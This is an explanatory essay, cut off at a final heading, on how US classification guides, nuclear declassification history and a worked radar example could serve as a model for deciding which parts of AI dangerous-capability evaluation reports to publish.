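# Classification guides and sanitization review as models for publishing AI evaluations

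## What classification guides and sanitization review are

A classification guide is a written record of decisions about secrecy. Officials divide a subject, such as a missile or a reactor program, into specific pieces of information and record whether each one needs protection, at what level, why and for how long. Each line of the guide is called a topic, or an "element of information" in US defense manuals. When someone later wants to publish a report on the subject, a reviewer compares the text with the guide and decides what has to be removed, a check called sanitization review. The United States has handled nuclear weapons information this way since 1946.

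People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities now have a similar problem. An evaluator may find something the public has good reason to know, for instance that a new model gives a beginner real help in growing a dangerous virus. The report behind that finding also contains the test questions, the model's best answers and notes on the steps where beginners usually fail, and some of that could help a person do harm. Publishing the whole report would spread those details, but outsiders can't check the conclusion if it is published alone. Someone has to decide which parts to publish, either by following rules written in advance or by judging each case as it comes up.

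### AI evaluations and model reports

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators may ask the model expert questions and grade the answers, or give it software tools and see whether it can break into a practice network. They may also run an uplift study, which measures what the model adds by comparing a group of people who attempt a task with its help to a group who attempt it with ordinary internet searches. Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outside companies and government institutes run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

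A model report is the developer's published account of a model and its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic call these reports system cards, and Google calls them model cards. For most readers, the report is the main evidence of what an evaluation found. In case-by-case redaction, the developer decides what to withhold from each report without a list of topics fixed beforehand. The developer can therefore protect facts that nobody foresaw, but outsiders cannot tell whether it treated similar facts alike, or whether an omission protects the public or the company.

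### How the US system sorts information

American officials classify information by the damage they expect its disclosure would cause. For nuclear information, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) reserves Top Secret for information vital to national security whose disclosure could do "exceptionally grave damage". Secret is for information whose disclosure could do serious damage, and Confidential is for information whose disclosure would pose an undue risk to the common defense and security. A presidential executive order governs most other secrets, and its test for Confidential is damage to national security. At every level, an official must be able to identify or describe the harm.

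Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) limits it to senior officials whose positions carry written authority to classify information "in the first instance". Everyone else does derivative classification, which means applying existing decisions to new documents. An engineer writing up a radar test, for example, looks up the radar's range in the classification guide and marks the paragraph accordingly, rather than deciding whether the range should be secret. The manual requires officials to put every original decision into a guide. An official who has no time to update the guide may write a memorandum instead, but must add the decision to the guide within a year.

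A guide also lists information that is unclassified. The regulation defines a guide as identifying whether specific information is classified, and a line marked "unclassified" means an author may include that fact in an unclassified document. Without such lines, a cautious author has to ask about every sentence or leave it out.

Information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified or moved to another category. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, slightly reworded, in the Act of 1954. Arvin Quist's history, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains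 that information fitting the definition belongs to the category from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it, which is why specialists call it "born classified". The category can include information the government does not own. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Under current rules, however, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare private work Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing.

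An official must act to make ordinary defense information secret, but Restricted Data stays secret until an official acts to make it public. A field of science could therefore stay secret merely because nobody had gotten around to declassifying it, and a guide that lists what is open becomes the usual way to release information.

### Sanitization, redaction, declassification and release

People often use these four words loosely. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test report says a radar picked up a small drone at 31 kilometers in seven trials out of nine, and the classification guide protects the exact range. Redaction means covering "31 kilometers" and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Sanitization means producing a version of the report without the protected information, by any method that works. The reviewer can cover the number, or can rewrite the sentence to say that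 the radar detected the drone beyond the required distance in most trials. The rewritten sentence reads better and keeps the finding, but it hides the fact that something was removed.

Declassification reverses the decision to protect a piece of information. If an official with the proper authority decides that the radar's range no longer needs protection, the figure can be restored wherever it was removed. (The regulations also use the word for a document that no longer contains anything classified.) Sanitization produces a new version of the report without the range, which stays classified.

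The Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared employees, explains that a declassified document still needs approval for public release because it may hold other kinds of sensitive information. The department also requires a headquarters review of any document on a classified subject that an author intends for the public, even if the author is sure it contains no classified information. An author who is equally sure about an internal document may skip the review. The stricter rule for public documents makes sense because nobody can recall a mistake once it is public.

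### How the first guide came about

Before there was a list of what to withhold, American physicists decided paper by paper. From early 1940, Leo Szilard and several colleagues voluntarily kept back results on uranium fission, including a measurement which indicated that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water, and never obtained enough of it. Withholding a single paper could therefore have a large effect, but the practice was inconsistent. Quist describes how the Princeton physicist Louis Turner held back a paper pointing toward plutonium, but *Physical Review* soon published a Berkeley report on neptunium that gave a clue to the same possibility. The British government protested the publication through its embassy. In June 1940, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit began to review fission papers before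 publication.

Written rules for release came with the Smyth Report, the official history of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, took on the work in March 1944 without knowing whether anyone would ever publish it. Looking back in 1962, Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, recalled that his superiors drew up criteria for what to include while he was writing, and put them into his orders. A fact had to matter to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or else be of true scientific interest and help to American researchers. It also had to pass a test of harmlessness, and there were several ways to do so:

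- Competent scientists already knew the fact, or could work it out from what they knew plus the news that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
- Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The last test is concrete, so reviewers who disagree about what fifteen people could do in a year are at least disagreeing about the same thing. Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's director, General Leslie Groves, then went through the final draft paragraph by paragraph to make sure the orders justified including everything in it.

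Applying the rules was harder than writing them. In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reproduces an April 1945 letter in which Smyth reported that Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry taken out, because the average scientist could hardly do such work without materials that were out of reach. Presumably, a fact that no outsider could use had little scientific value to weigh against the risk of publishing it. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied" and began another revision.

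Smyth recalled that two groups with opposite aims wanted the report. Some project leaders thought that citizens had to understand what the bomb meant for world politics. Those responsible for secrecy thought that too many people knew too much for silence to last, and that a fairly full official account would limit what anybody else could say. Groves stated that limit in the foreword, writing that the volume contained everything releasable and that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The War Department released the report on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report worked as a crude classification guide, since scientists could repeat what was in it but had to keep quiet about the rest.

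The report also gave a lopsided picture. The published chapter on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, hardly goes past April 1943 and omits implosion, the method of detonation on which the laboratory had worked hardest. Only two paragraphs cover the plutonium works at Hanford, which took a fifth of the project's resources. Wellerstein calls these cuts silent and adds that chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years about being left out of the official history. Smyth thought the balance was right. He named two omitted secrets, the construction of the barriers used to enrich uranium and the unexpected absorption of neutrons by xenon, which nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. He argued that both would be of enormous value to a bomb builder but of little use to a citizen trying to understand the project. He was judging his own work, however, and the xenon effect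 was not completely omitted, because the first printing alluded to it in one sentence that Groves had to remove from the Princeton edition.

In November 1945 Groves appointed a committee of seven scientists under Tolman, including Robert Oppenheimer, to propose a declassification policy. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), traces this decision to scientists who wanted more freedom of research and to contractors who wanted the Army to declassify reports on their wartime work. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later became one of the reviewers, described the committee's reasoning in *Physics Today* in November 1950. The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term. It conceded that close control might make sense if war was likely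 within five or ten years, but said it would "weaken us disastrously for the future".

The committee therefore weighed whether to release each kind of information. The case for release was stronger if outsiders already knew the information or could easily get it through theory or minor experiments, or if it would advance American science and technology. The committee counted any harm to the country's military or international position against release. It then sorted a long list of topics into three classes.

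| Class | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Declassify at once | Instruments of general use; fluorine chemistry; elementary reactor theory; most medical research |
| II | Declassify when international events allow | Nuclear characteristics of certain critical isotopes; operation of production units; theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | Hold until the threat of atomic war really falls | Weapon design; stockpiles; production figures |

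Some entries included reasons. Fluorine chemistry went into Class I because industry needed it. Most of the chemistry and metallurgy of about a dozen sensitive materials also went into Class I, only seven months after General Groves had wanted such work kept out of the Smyth Report. The war had ended in between, and a panel of scientists gave more weight to a fact's usefulness than Groves had.

The committee also proposed a review process in which a laboratory director would vouch that a paper did not conflict with the guide, a technically trained reviewer would check it in detail, and a central office would decide whether to release it. The office was meant to release information as well as protect it. It had a duty to see that suitable material came out "as expeditiously and completely as possible", and the committee's second report urged it to demand papers from directors who had not sent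 them. Manley dates the first declassification guide to March 30, 1946, while OSTI counts four guides by the end of that month. The guide was itself secret because, as Manley pointed out, nobody can define exactly what must stay secret without revealing some of it. The committee's reports also stayed classified until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

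Reviewers had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant. Progress was slow partly because the public feared anything connected with the atom. The Atomic Energy Commission did not formally recognize areas of research that were open from the start until September 1948. After that, the head of a laboratory could release papers in those areas without approval from Washington. Sixty percent of the 1,250 papers declassified in 1949 never went through the central office.

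Manley compared this with the handling of a general article about the bomb, which raised policy questions that no guide covered. A technical paper followed a fairly well-defined path and was approved, or withheld for reasonably definite reasons. The general article could pass through a dozen offices, collect conflicting comments, go around again, and end up on the president's desk. Manley designed the example to hit every obstacle, so few real articles can have met them all. The subjects also differed, because the committee had deliberately left stockpiles and military policy to the president and Congress, and those questions might have been slow to settle under any system. But Manley had spent more than two years as a senior reviewer, and he insisted that the article's route existed.

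## Deciding which facts deserve protection

Manley's technical paper moved quickly because someone had already decided which facts were secret. The 2025 Department of Defense manual that limits who may make such decisions also explains how to make them. Officials do most of the work before drafting the guide. They check that they may classify the information, look for guides that already cover it, find out what other people know about it, and work out what harm disclosure would do.

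### Checks before the analysis

An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of the categories in the president's executive order, such as weapons systems or intelligence activities. Outside the nuclear field, these conditions exclude most private research.

Another condition is that no other official has already classified the same information. The Defense Technical Information Center keeps an index of guides, and anyone writing a new one has to search it. The same radio may go into a tank, a ship and a helicopter, and the Navy gains little by protecting the radio's frequencies if the Army prints them in a manual. When two organizations protect similar information at different levels, the officials responsible for both must know about the difference and address it accurately in their guides.

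Officials then survey what researchers at home and abroad have published, what Americans know but have not published, and what friendly and unfriendly countries have kept to themselves. They also need to know how much foreigners have learned about the unpublished American work. A library search covers only published work, so the department tells guide writers to consult intelligence specialists as well as technical ones. Without this survey, an official might try to protect something that is already in a foreign textbook.

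The main test for classifying information is whether an official can describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. This test comes from Executive Order 13526, the current presidential order on classification, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*. The official should also be ready to put the specific damage in writing if a colleague challenges the decision, a citizen requests the document or the question comes up in court. Information stays unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

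Officials choose a level by estimating how much of an organization's work the disclosure would stop. Confidential applies if it would prevent the organization from performing one or more of its primary functions, and Secret applies if it would prevent a significant proportion of them. Top Secret is for catastrophic losses, and the department's examples include loss of life and armed aggression against the United States or its allies.

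Arvin Quist, who wrote the history of the Atomic Energy Act, was a classification officer at Oak Ridge, a nuclear site in Tennessee. His handbook of principles, *Security Classification of Information* (1993), recommends starting with a precise definition of the information and finishing with a precise reason for protecting it. If nobody can state the reason, or can state it only vaguely, the information probably should not be classified. A written reason also helps other people spot a bad decision and helps later reviewers see when the reason no longer applies. In 1970 the Department of Defense named the lack of a specific rationale as one of three major factors in overclassification.

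An articulate official can still describe some damage from almost any disclosure. Steven Aftergood (2011), reviewing secrecy policy under President Obama, concluded that its principles were too broad to guide officials clearly on particular topics, so bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy were likely to shape their decisions. The detailed questions in the defense manual limit this discretion somewhat, because officials who answer them must say who would use the information and how.

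### The ten analyses

An appendix to the manual contains more than fifty questions, grouped into ten analyses, to help officials find information that gives the country an advantage. Officials must still show that disclosing this information would cause damage.

| Analysis | What officials ask |
|---|---|
| Performance or capability | What does the system do better, faster or more cheaply than anything like it, and would the figures help an enemy? |
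| Uniqueness | What does the United States alone know, and how close have other countries come? |
| Technological lead time | How much sooner could another country catch up if it had the details? |
| Element of surprise | Do other countries know about the achievement, and when will the surprise wear off? |
| Vulnerabilities and weaknesses | Where could the system fail, and would that knowledge help an enemy defeat it? |
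| Specifications | Would a size, shape, material or composition give away the source of the advantage? |
| Critical elements | Which things really make the system work, and which details about them reveal the advantage? |
| Manufacturing technology | Did the makers develop methods that are new, necessary and unknown elsewhere? |
| Associations | Would a harmless fact reveal a secret to someone who combined it with other facts, people or companies? |
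| Ability to protect | Would classification really keep the information secret, for how long, and would another method work as well? |

**Vulnerabilities.** Officials first consider which weaknesses could make the system fail, and how often or how badly it would fail. They then ask which parts an enemy could counter, and how much knowing about those parts would help in planning the attack. They ask the same about the system's defenses against countermeasures, which may be obvious to outsiders or unexpected. Ordinary performance figures can matter too, since an enemy who knows an aircraft's top speed knows how fast an interceptor has to be. Under the 2025 manual, officials also consider whether someone could use artificial intelligence to piece a capability together from scattered data.

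Classifying a weakness achieves little if anyone who looks at the equipment can see it. Other weaknesses can stay hidden, but hiding them does harm. Quist's chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* lists poor peer review among the harms of secrecy, because few qualified outsiders have clearances. Keeping a flaw secret also leaves few people to work on repairing it.

To assess **lead time**, officials estimate how much time and money the information would save a rival. They ask how long the work took, whether it was a concentrated effort or gradual development, and which details would help someone else finish sooner. Quist cites an estimate that a warhead designed to attack hardened structures cost the United States about $10 million to develop, but that an adversary who knew which technical approach had worked could develop it for about $2 million.

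A rival can sometimes benefit just from learning that something is possible. Officials following the manual therefore ask whether news of an achievement, even without technical details, would lead another country to speed up its own work. This is a reason to keep a project's existence secret in its early years, but it largely disappears once the project is public.

Quist reports a general opinion that secrecy makes most sense when a country is far ahead of its rivals. A large lead often comes from a revolutionary advance, which others are less likely to discover on their own. Small leads usually come from gradual improvements that rivals will soon make too, so controls work only briefly. A country level with its rivals, or slightly behind, generally does better to keep the work open and let its scientists talk to each other. A country far behind may still benefit from openness, except where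 the information reveals a weakness.

A delay can be useful even if the secret eventually gets out. Classification and other controls slowed uranium enrichment programs in Brazil and South Africa. Quist cites a report that the delays gave leaders who opposed building nuclear weapons more time to gain political control and end the programs.

**Ability to protect.** This analysis has only two questions, but in five of the other nine analyses, officials also ask whether they can protect the information or for how long. Secrecy is hard to keep when thousands of people need a fact for their work, or when the equipment reveals it in use. Officials can still protect such a fact until the equipment enters service. They also have to consider other methods of protection, such as a confidentiality agreement with a supplier, which may be enough.

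A leak does not automatically end protection, but the responsible official must review the decision and may find that further protection is unrealistic. Quist notes that unnecessary secrecy also does harm inside a program, because staff who have to guard something every foreign engineer knows take less care with the real secrets.

The ten analyses do not produce a score, and their results can conflict. Officials might hide a missile's accuracy because it would help an enemy plan, or announce it to deter the enemy. The manual includes the question of whether they should make a performance figure known "as a show of force". Quist gives a related example from 1962, when President Kennedy released classified intelligence about the Soviet missile bases in Cuba to show the Soviet government how much the Americans knew.

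### What a test produces

The appendix also lists specific kinds of information that officials should consider, and one of the lists covers testing:

- dates, schedule and location
- objectives, both general and specific
- plans
- required equipment or personnel
- output, both raw and analyzed
- results, meaning analysis, conclusions and reports

The list is useful because it divides what people usually call "the test results" into separate items. Being listed does not in itself make an item secret. Officials can release the conclusion that a system passed and still protect recordings that an engineer could use to calculate how the system works. They can also announce a general objective, such as checking performance in bad weather, but protect the specific objective if it would reveal a suspected fault. Plans need a separate decision because they may describe tests that the system has not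 yet undergone.

A conclusion is safe to release only if readers can't infer the protected data from it. For example, "the system passed" reveals very little if the pass mark is secret, but if the pass mark is public, readers learn the system's minimum performance.

### Reasons officials may not use

The Department of Defense forbids officials to classify information for any of these purposes:

- to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative mistakes
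- to spare anyone embarrassment, whether an individual or an institution
- to hold back competitors
- to block or slow the release of facts that national security gives no reason to protect

The ban also covers keeping information classified or refusing to declassify it for the same purposes. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations contain all four prohibitions and add two. Officials may not choose an improper classification level to restrict who sees information, and they may not withhold information that concerns only the physical environment or the health and safety of workers or the public.

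These are rules about motive, so they don't make embarrassing information unclassified. Suppose an inspector finds that guards at a weapons depot leave a gate unlocked at night. The finding embarrasses the commander, but publishing it before anyone fixes the gate would also help a thief. An official may protect it for the second reason and not for the first, though from outside the two decisions look identical. The written description of the damage is therefore the main evidence of which reason the official had. It also suggests an end date, because once the gate has a working lock only the embarrassment remains. (A private company, which has rivals and shareholders, might find such a list harder to accept.)

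### Counting the benefits of release

The defense test is about damage and does not require officials to weigh the possible benefits of disclosure, but the nuclear rules do. When new information fits the definition of Restricted Data, the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification considers seven criteria before deciding whether it should stay secret. Four concern harm: whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise endanger American weapons, significantly help potential adversaries toward a nuclear capability, help terrorists, or hurt foreign relations. Another is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable people, that classifying it would make the program look foolish.

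The remaining two criteria concern the benefits of release. The director considers whether release would benefit public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth, and whether it would benefit government programs by lowering costs or improving public acceptance.

The Energy Department uses the same seven criteria to decide whether to classify new information and whether to declassify Restricted Data, though different officials make the two decisions. If there is significant doubt about new information, the director must not classify it. The regulation applies that rule only to the initial decision, so someone who wants an old secret released cannot rely on doubt in the same way.

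Officials start from two lists of presumptions in the regulation, one of areas that are generally secret and one of areas that are generally open, and anyone who wants a different answer has to argue for it. The lists often divide a single subject by level of detail. General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are presumptively open, while details of the critical steps are presumptively secret. The fact, time and location of an American nuclear test are open, as is a yield range such as "20-150 kilotons". The public can learn roughly how large an explosion was without learning the exact yield, from which a weapons designer could learn much more.

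Quist argued that officials should weigh the benefits of disclosure in most classification decisions. He made an exception for information from foreign governments, the identities of confidential foreign sources, and intelligence sources and methods, because the rules presumed that disclosing any of these would do damage. He was writing under an earlier executive order with much the same damage test. He thought good classifiers already asked a question the order left out. After asking whether disclosure could do damage and whether that damage was reasonable to expect, they asked whether it exceeded the benefit of making the information public.

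He deliberately made the two sides unequal in scope. Only damage to national security counts against release, and he followed the Supreme Court in reading that term narrowly, as the nation's safety rather than its general welfare. Any benefit to the country counts in favor, including faster scientific progress, new commercial products, lower security costs and better public debate. Secrecy can raise prices, for example. In one purchase, a supplier with security clearance charged about $1,800 per unit, while a supplier without clearance charged $854 or less.

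To assess the damage from releasing information, Quist asked whom it would help and how much. The Soviet Union had mastered uranium enrichment long before and would have learned little from American methods, but the United States kept them secret because they would have been very valuable to a country trying to build its first bomb. An official who considered only the most advanced adversary would underestimate the damage from releasing them.

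The only numerical threshold Quist knew of was the Smyth Report's test of what 15 scientists could discover in a year, and he thought the Energy Department should still use it. Information that a rival could get with less than 15 person-years of effort would not be worth classifying. He noted that the test assumes the rival already understands the principles and only has to do the work, for example by measuring a physical constant. It would be a poor guide to an idea that nobody else has had. Scientists can also do far more in a person-year of laboratory work today than in 1945, so 15 person-years is now a weaker barrier.

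Quist held that citizens debating policy have more use for information about strategic choices, public spending and the conduct of officials than for technical details such as design data. He cited the 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The judge found "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate.

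The two sides have no common unit, so nobody can say how much public understanding is worth a month of a rival's time. In a further chapter, Quist looked for a standard in the courts' rules for weighing evidence. J. William Leonard, who had directed the office that oversees classification across the government, proposed a simpler one in a speech that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New "Balancing Test" Proposed for Use in Classifying Information* (2008) summarized. Under his test, officials would compare the damage to national security from withholding a fact with the damage from disclosing it. This measures both sides in the same terms and would identify cases where secrecy keeps a warning from the people who need it, but it would ignore benefits unrelated to security. A State Department rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination in disputed cases* (2001), let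 the public interest outweigh the need for protection, but only in exceptional cases and only when officials were considering declassification.

### Worked example: a radar's maximum range

The invented radar detected a small drone at 31 kilometers in seven of nine trials. An official with the right authority is preparing the program's guide and has to decide whether to protect the radar's maximum range, which is on the department's list of performance data.

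The official first defines the information. "Maximum range" is ambiguous because a radar can detect an airliner from much farther away than a small drone. The official defines it as the greatest distance at which the radar detects a small drone in most trials.

The information is eligible, since the Army paid for the radar and the executive order covers the capabilities of military systems. No existing guide covers this radar, but the index lists one that classifies an older model's range as Secret. The survey shows that the Army's public purchasing notice required detection at 20 kilometers. Foreign companies advertise similar radars with ranges of about 25 kilometers. Nobody has published the 31-kilometer figure.

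Lead time is a weak reason for keeping the number secret. Other countries already build comparable radars, and the number would not help them build better ones. Uniqueness and surprise add little to the case, for much the same reason. Specifications, critical elements and manufacturing methods may well need protection, but under separate topics.

By contrast, the official can explain in two sentences how revealing the exact detection distance would expose a vulnerability. An opponent who knew the distance could choose launch points just outside it, and could compare it with a map of radar sites to find gaps in coverage.

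The analysis of associations shows that a radar's range against one target can reveal its range against another. Under the standard textbook formula, a radar's range grows with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, which measures how strongly the target reflects the signal. If an airliner has 10,000 times the cross-section of a small drone, the radar should detect it about ten times as far away. A brochure that gave the range against airliners as 310 kilometers would therefore reveal the protected figure of 31 kilometers for small drones, so the official extends the topic to cover the range against any stated target.

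The Army can keep the radar's range only partly secret, because outsiders can photograph the antenna and guess at the power. Range depends on the fourth root of power, so an engineer whose estimate of the power is uncertain by a factor of 16 can still estimate the range to within a factor of two, say between 22 and 44 kilometers. Protecting the exact figure still denies opponents the precision they would need to find the gaps. That benefit will shrink as the radar goes into use and opponents observe how it responds.

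The official also considers what the public would gain. Taxpayers have good reason to ask whether the radar does what the Army bought it to do, but they don't need the exact range to find out. The official leaves the statement "the radar met its 20-kilometer requirement" unclassified and classifies the measured range as Confidential, because disclosing the range would defeat one primary function, early warning, and leave the others working. Protection lasts ten years or until the Army retires the radar, whichever comes first. The official also contacts the office that protects the older radar's range as Secret, so that both guides can account for the difference.

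Now suppose the radar had managed only 14 kilometers. Announcing that it missed a public 20-kilometer requirement would embarrass the program and tell an opponent that the range is below 20. If the radar is still a prototype, an opponent can do very little with that knowledge, and the case for telling the public about the failure is strong. If it already guards a base, the announcement may do real damage until the Army fixes or replaces the radar. Until then, the official could protect the failure as well as the number, but only because of the danger to the base, not the embarrassment.

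## Writing the table of protected topics

The official has now decided what to protect about the invented radar. Engineers, contractors and press officers will apply those decisions to documents the official never sees, so the guide has to be clear to people who didn't help write it. The Department of Defense manual therefore prescribes a layout. The cover gives a title (not just an acronym), a date and limits on who may have a copy. The official signs a foreword, and a general section explains how to challenge a decision and names an office that answers questions. The decisions go in a table, which the official must use even when issuing a memorandum instead because time is short.

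A real guide can have hundreds of lines. Here are six for the radar:

| | Topic | Level | Reason | Declassify | Dissemination | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fact that the Army has tested the radar, with the dates and place of completed trials | Unclassified | | | | |
| 2 | The fact that the radar met its 20-kilometer requirement | Unclassified | | | | Do not add a measured distance |
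| 3 | The greatest distance at which the radar detects a small drone in most trials, or the equivalent distance for any other stated target | Confidential | 1.4(a) | After ten years, or when the Army retires the radar, if sooner | | The older model's range is Secret; see its guide |
| 4 | The distance in line 3, together with the location of an operating radar | Secret | 1.4(a) | As line 3; drops to Confidential when the radar leaves the site | No foreign nationals | |
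| 5 | The supplier's drawings of the antenna mount | CUI | | | | CUI category: controlled technical information |
| 6 | The number of radars on a border, the border's length and the fact that coverage has no gaps, all in one document | Confidential | 1.4(a) | As line 3 | | Any two of the three are unclassified |

### The columns

**Topic.** The manual calls for wording clear and specific enough to keep mistakes to a minimum. If a line lacks detail, users will interpret it for themselves, some too strictly and some too loosely. A line also shouldn't be so broad that users have to call the responsible office for an answer. If line 3 read only "radar performance", it would cover the 20-kilometer requirement, which the Army has already published, and a writer would have to guess whether it also covered the radar's warm-up time. Line 3 is long because it repeats the definition from the analysis,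 including the other targets from which an engineer could calculate the drone figure.

**Level.** The only permitted entries are "Unclassified", "CUI" (controlled unclassified information) and the three classification levels. CUI is unclassified information that a law or government policy still requires officials to control, such as some technical data. The official table has a separate column for the CUI category, but the sample puts the category under remarks.

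The **Reason** entry only cites a category from section 1.4 of the executive order, such as 1.4(a), which covers military plans, weapons systems and operations. The citation establishes that the information is eligible for protection, but not what harm disclosure would do. Much of what an army does would fit under 1.4(a).

Officials can tie declassification to a date or to an event that somebody can independently verify. If they choose an event, they also need to set a latest date, because the event may never happen. The limit is 25 years, with exceptions for information that would identify a human intelligence source or reveal key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The period depends on how long the information stays sensitive, not on its classification level. For example, the date of an attack may be Top Secret but useless to an enemy two days later. Officials can also lower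 the level before the period ends, as in line 4.

**Dissemination.** The level reflects how much harm disclosure would do, and dissemination controls narrow the audience further. The best known, NOFORN, keeps information from foreign nationals and is easy to overuse. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) mentions a memorandum, issued that October, on using NOFORN appropriately to reduce unnecessary barriers to sharing with allies. If an ally hosted one of the radars, the NOFORN marking on line 4 would hide the radar's range from some of the soldiers who depend on it, so the official would have to choose a different control.

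**Remarks** are free text, and often point to another guide.

The format helps only if officials fill it in. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Development and Maintenance of Department of Defense Security Classification* (2022) examined 43 guides and found levels missing in 34, reasons in 23 and durations in 16.

### Why each line has one level

The manual forbids officials from saving space by merging lines 2, 3 and 4 into "detection range: Unclassified to Secret". It also forbids the phrase "at a minimum". A range of levels leaves the decision to the user, who has no authority to make it and may know much less than the official about the harm. Users then have an incentive to choose Secret every time, since a document marked too high causes less trouble for its author than a leak.

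When extra detail would change the classification level, officials must write a separate line for each level and make clear when each applies. An opponent who knows only the distance knows roughly how far away to launch. If the opponent also knows where a particular radar is, it can plan a route to a particular base, and the base's defenders could lose both their warning and the time to respond. The official judges that this would defeat a significant proportion of the radar's functions, which is the test for Secret.

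Line 2 has a similar limit, since it covers only a pass. A failure would need at least two more lines, because the answer would depend on whether the radar was still a prototype or already guarding a base.

Officials may leave a level undecided if they direct the user to someone who has decided it. One of the manual's examples, about intelligence products that support a partner's operation, sets no level and refers the user to the operation's classification. According to the remark beside it, operations vary from sensitive but unclassified diplomacy to covert action. A user who follows the reference should still find a single level rather than a range, provided the partner has written one down.

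### Listing what is open

The table includes lines 1 and 2 because the manual requires it to cover unclassified information as well as classified information. A press officer can compare lines 2 and 3 to see where the boundary is.

Open lines can take up a large part of a guide. In 2017, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, merged many of its guides into one. According to the agency's briefing *The Consolidated NGA (CoNGA) Security Classification Guide (SCG)*, 266 of the merged guide's 558 lines were unclassified.

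Sometimes facts that are harmless separately reveal a secret together, and officials can protect the combination through **classification by compilation**. In line 6, suppose ten radars cover a straight border of 600 kilometers without gaps. Each must cover 60 kilometers, 30 in each direction, so the range is at least 30 kilometers, close to the protected figure of 31. To be classified, the combination must reveal something new, not just gather a lot of information in one place, and officials must be able to describe the damage. The guide must also specify which combination it covers, at what level and for how long. Line 6 applies only to single documents, so an opponent can get around it by reading two. If all three facts are likely to become public somewhere, the official would do better to classify one of them, probably the absence of gaps.

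### "Value", "Damage" and "Unclassified"

So far a user can see that the range is Confidential but not why. The current manual therefore requires three short statements directly beneath every classified line. "Value" explains why the information deserves protection at that level, given the mission it supports. "Damage" describes the harm to national security that officials expect from disclosure. "Unclassified" gives the user a way to discuss the subject openly, or reads "N/A" if there isn't one. For the radar, they might look like this:

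| Line | Value | Damage | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Uncertainty about the range makes a drone attack harder to plan | An opponent could launch from just outside the range and shorten the warning | "The radar met its requirement to detect small drones at 20 kilometers." |
| 4 | Hides which approaches to a particular base the radar covers | An opponent could plan a route to that base, and its defenders could lose both warning and time to respond | "The Army uses this radar to protect some of its bases." |
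| 6 | Stops readers from calculating the range from deployment figures | As line 3 | Give any two of the facts and omit the third |

NGA devised the statements during a review of its 65 guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (2017) reported that a core team of over 30 people spent more than 2,000 hours on the work and went through over 3,000 lines in three months. The team merged 37 guides into one and removed most of the lines. Each of the 292 classified lines that remained got a set of statements.

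The executive order doesn't require officials to write any of this down, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. According to the Department of Defense review, the National Security Agency began a similar consolidation in 2018 and had experts write damage statements for all its classified lines to settle whether the levels were too high or too low.

"Value" and "Damage" often express the same idea in different ways. In one of the manual's examples, the value of hiding an advanced intelligence method is that it protects a technical advantage, and the damage from revealing it is that adversaries could copy the method or nullify the advantage. "Damage" is probably more useful, since it's harder to write without saying who would do what with the information.

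The "Unclassified" statement helps a writer who wants to publish. Mark Bradley, who directed the office that oversees classification across the government, told the Federation that the open paraphrase alone could "move the needle towards reducing overclassification". NGA did lower the level of 45 lines, but during the same review, so nobody can tell how much the statements contributed. Bradley also doubted that the method would spread easily. NGA has a fairly narrow mission and a strong need to share its work, while the Central Intelligence Agency, for instance, is less centralized and would find it harder.

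An open statement can also be too vague to be useful. For intelligence methods more advanced than anything in use outside the government, a writer following the manual's example may reveal that the agency "seeks to capitalize on new and emerging technologies, sources, and methods", which readers would already expect. The statement for line 3 is more useful because it answers the taxpayers' question about the radar. Copying the guide's wording also keeps press officers from revealing more than the fact that the radar passed. Without agreed wording, one might write "just over 20 kilometers" and another "well beyond 20 kilometers", and a careful reader would learn something from each.

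### How nuclear guides word their topics

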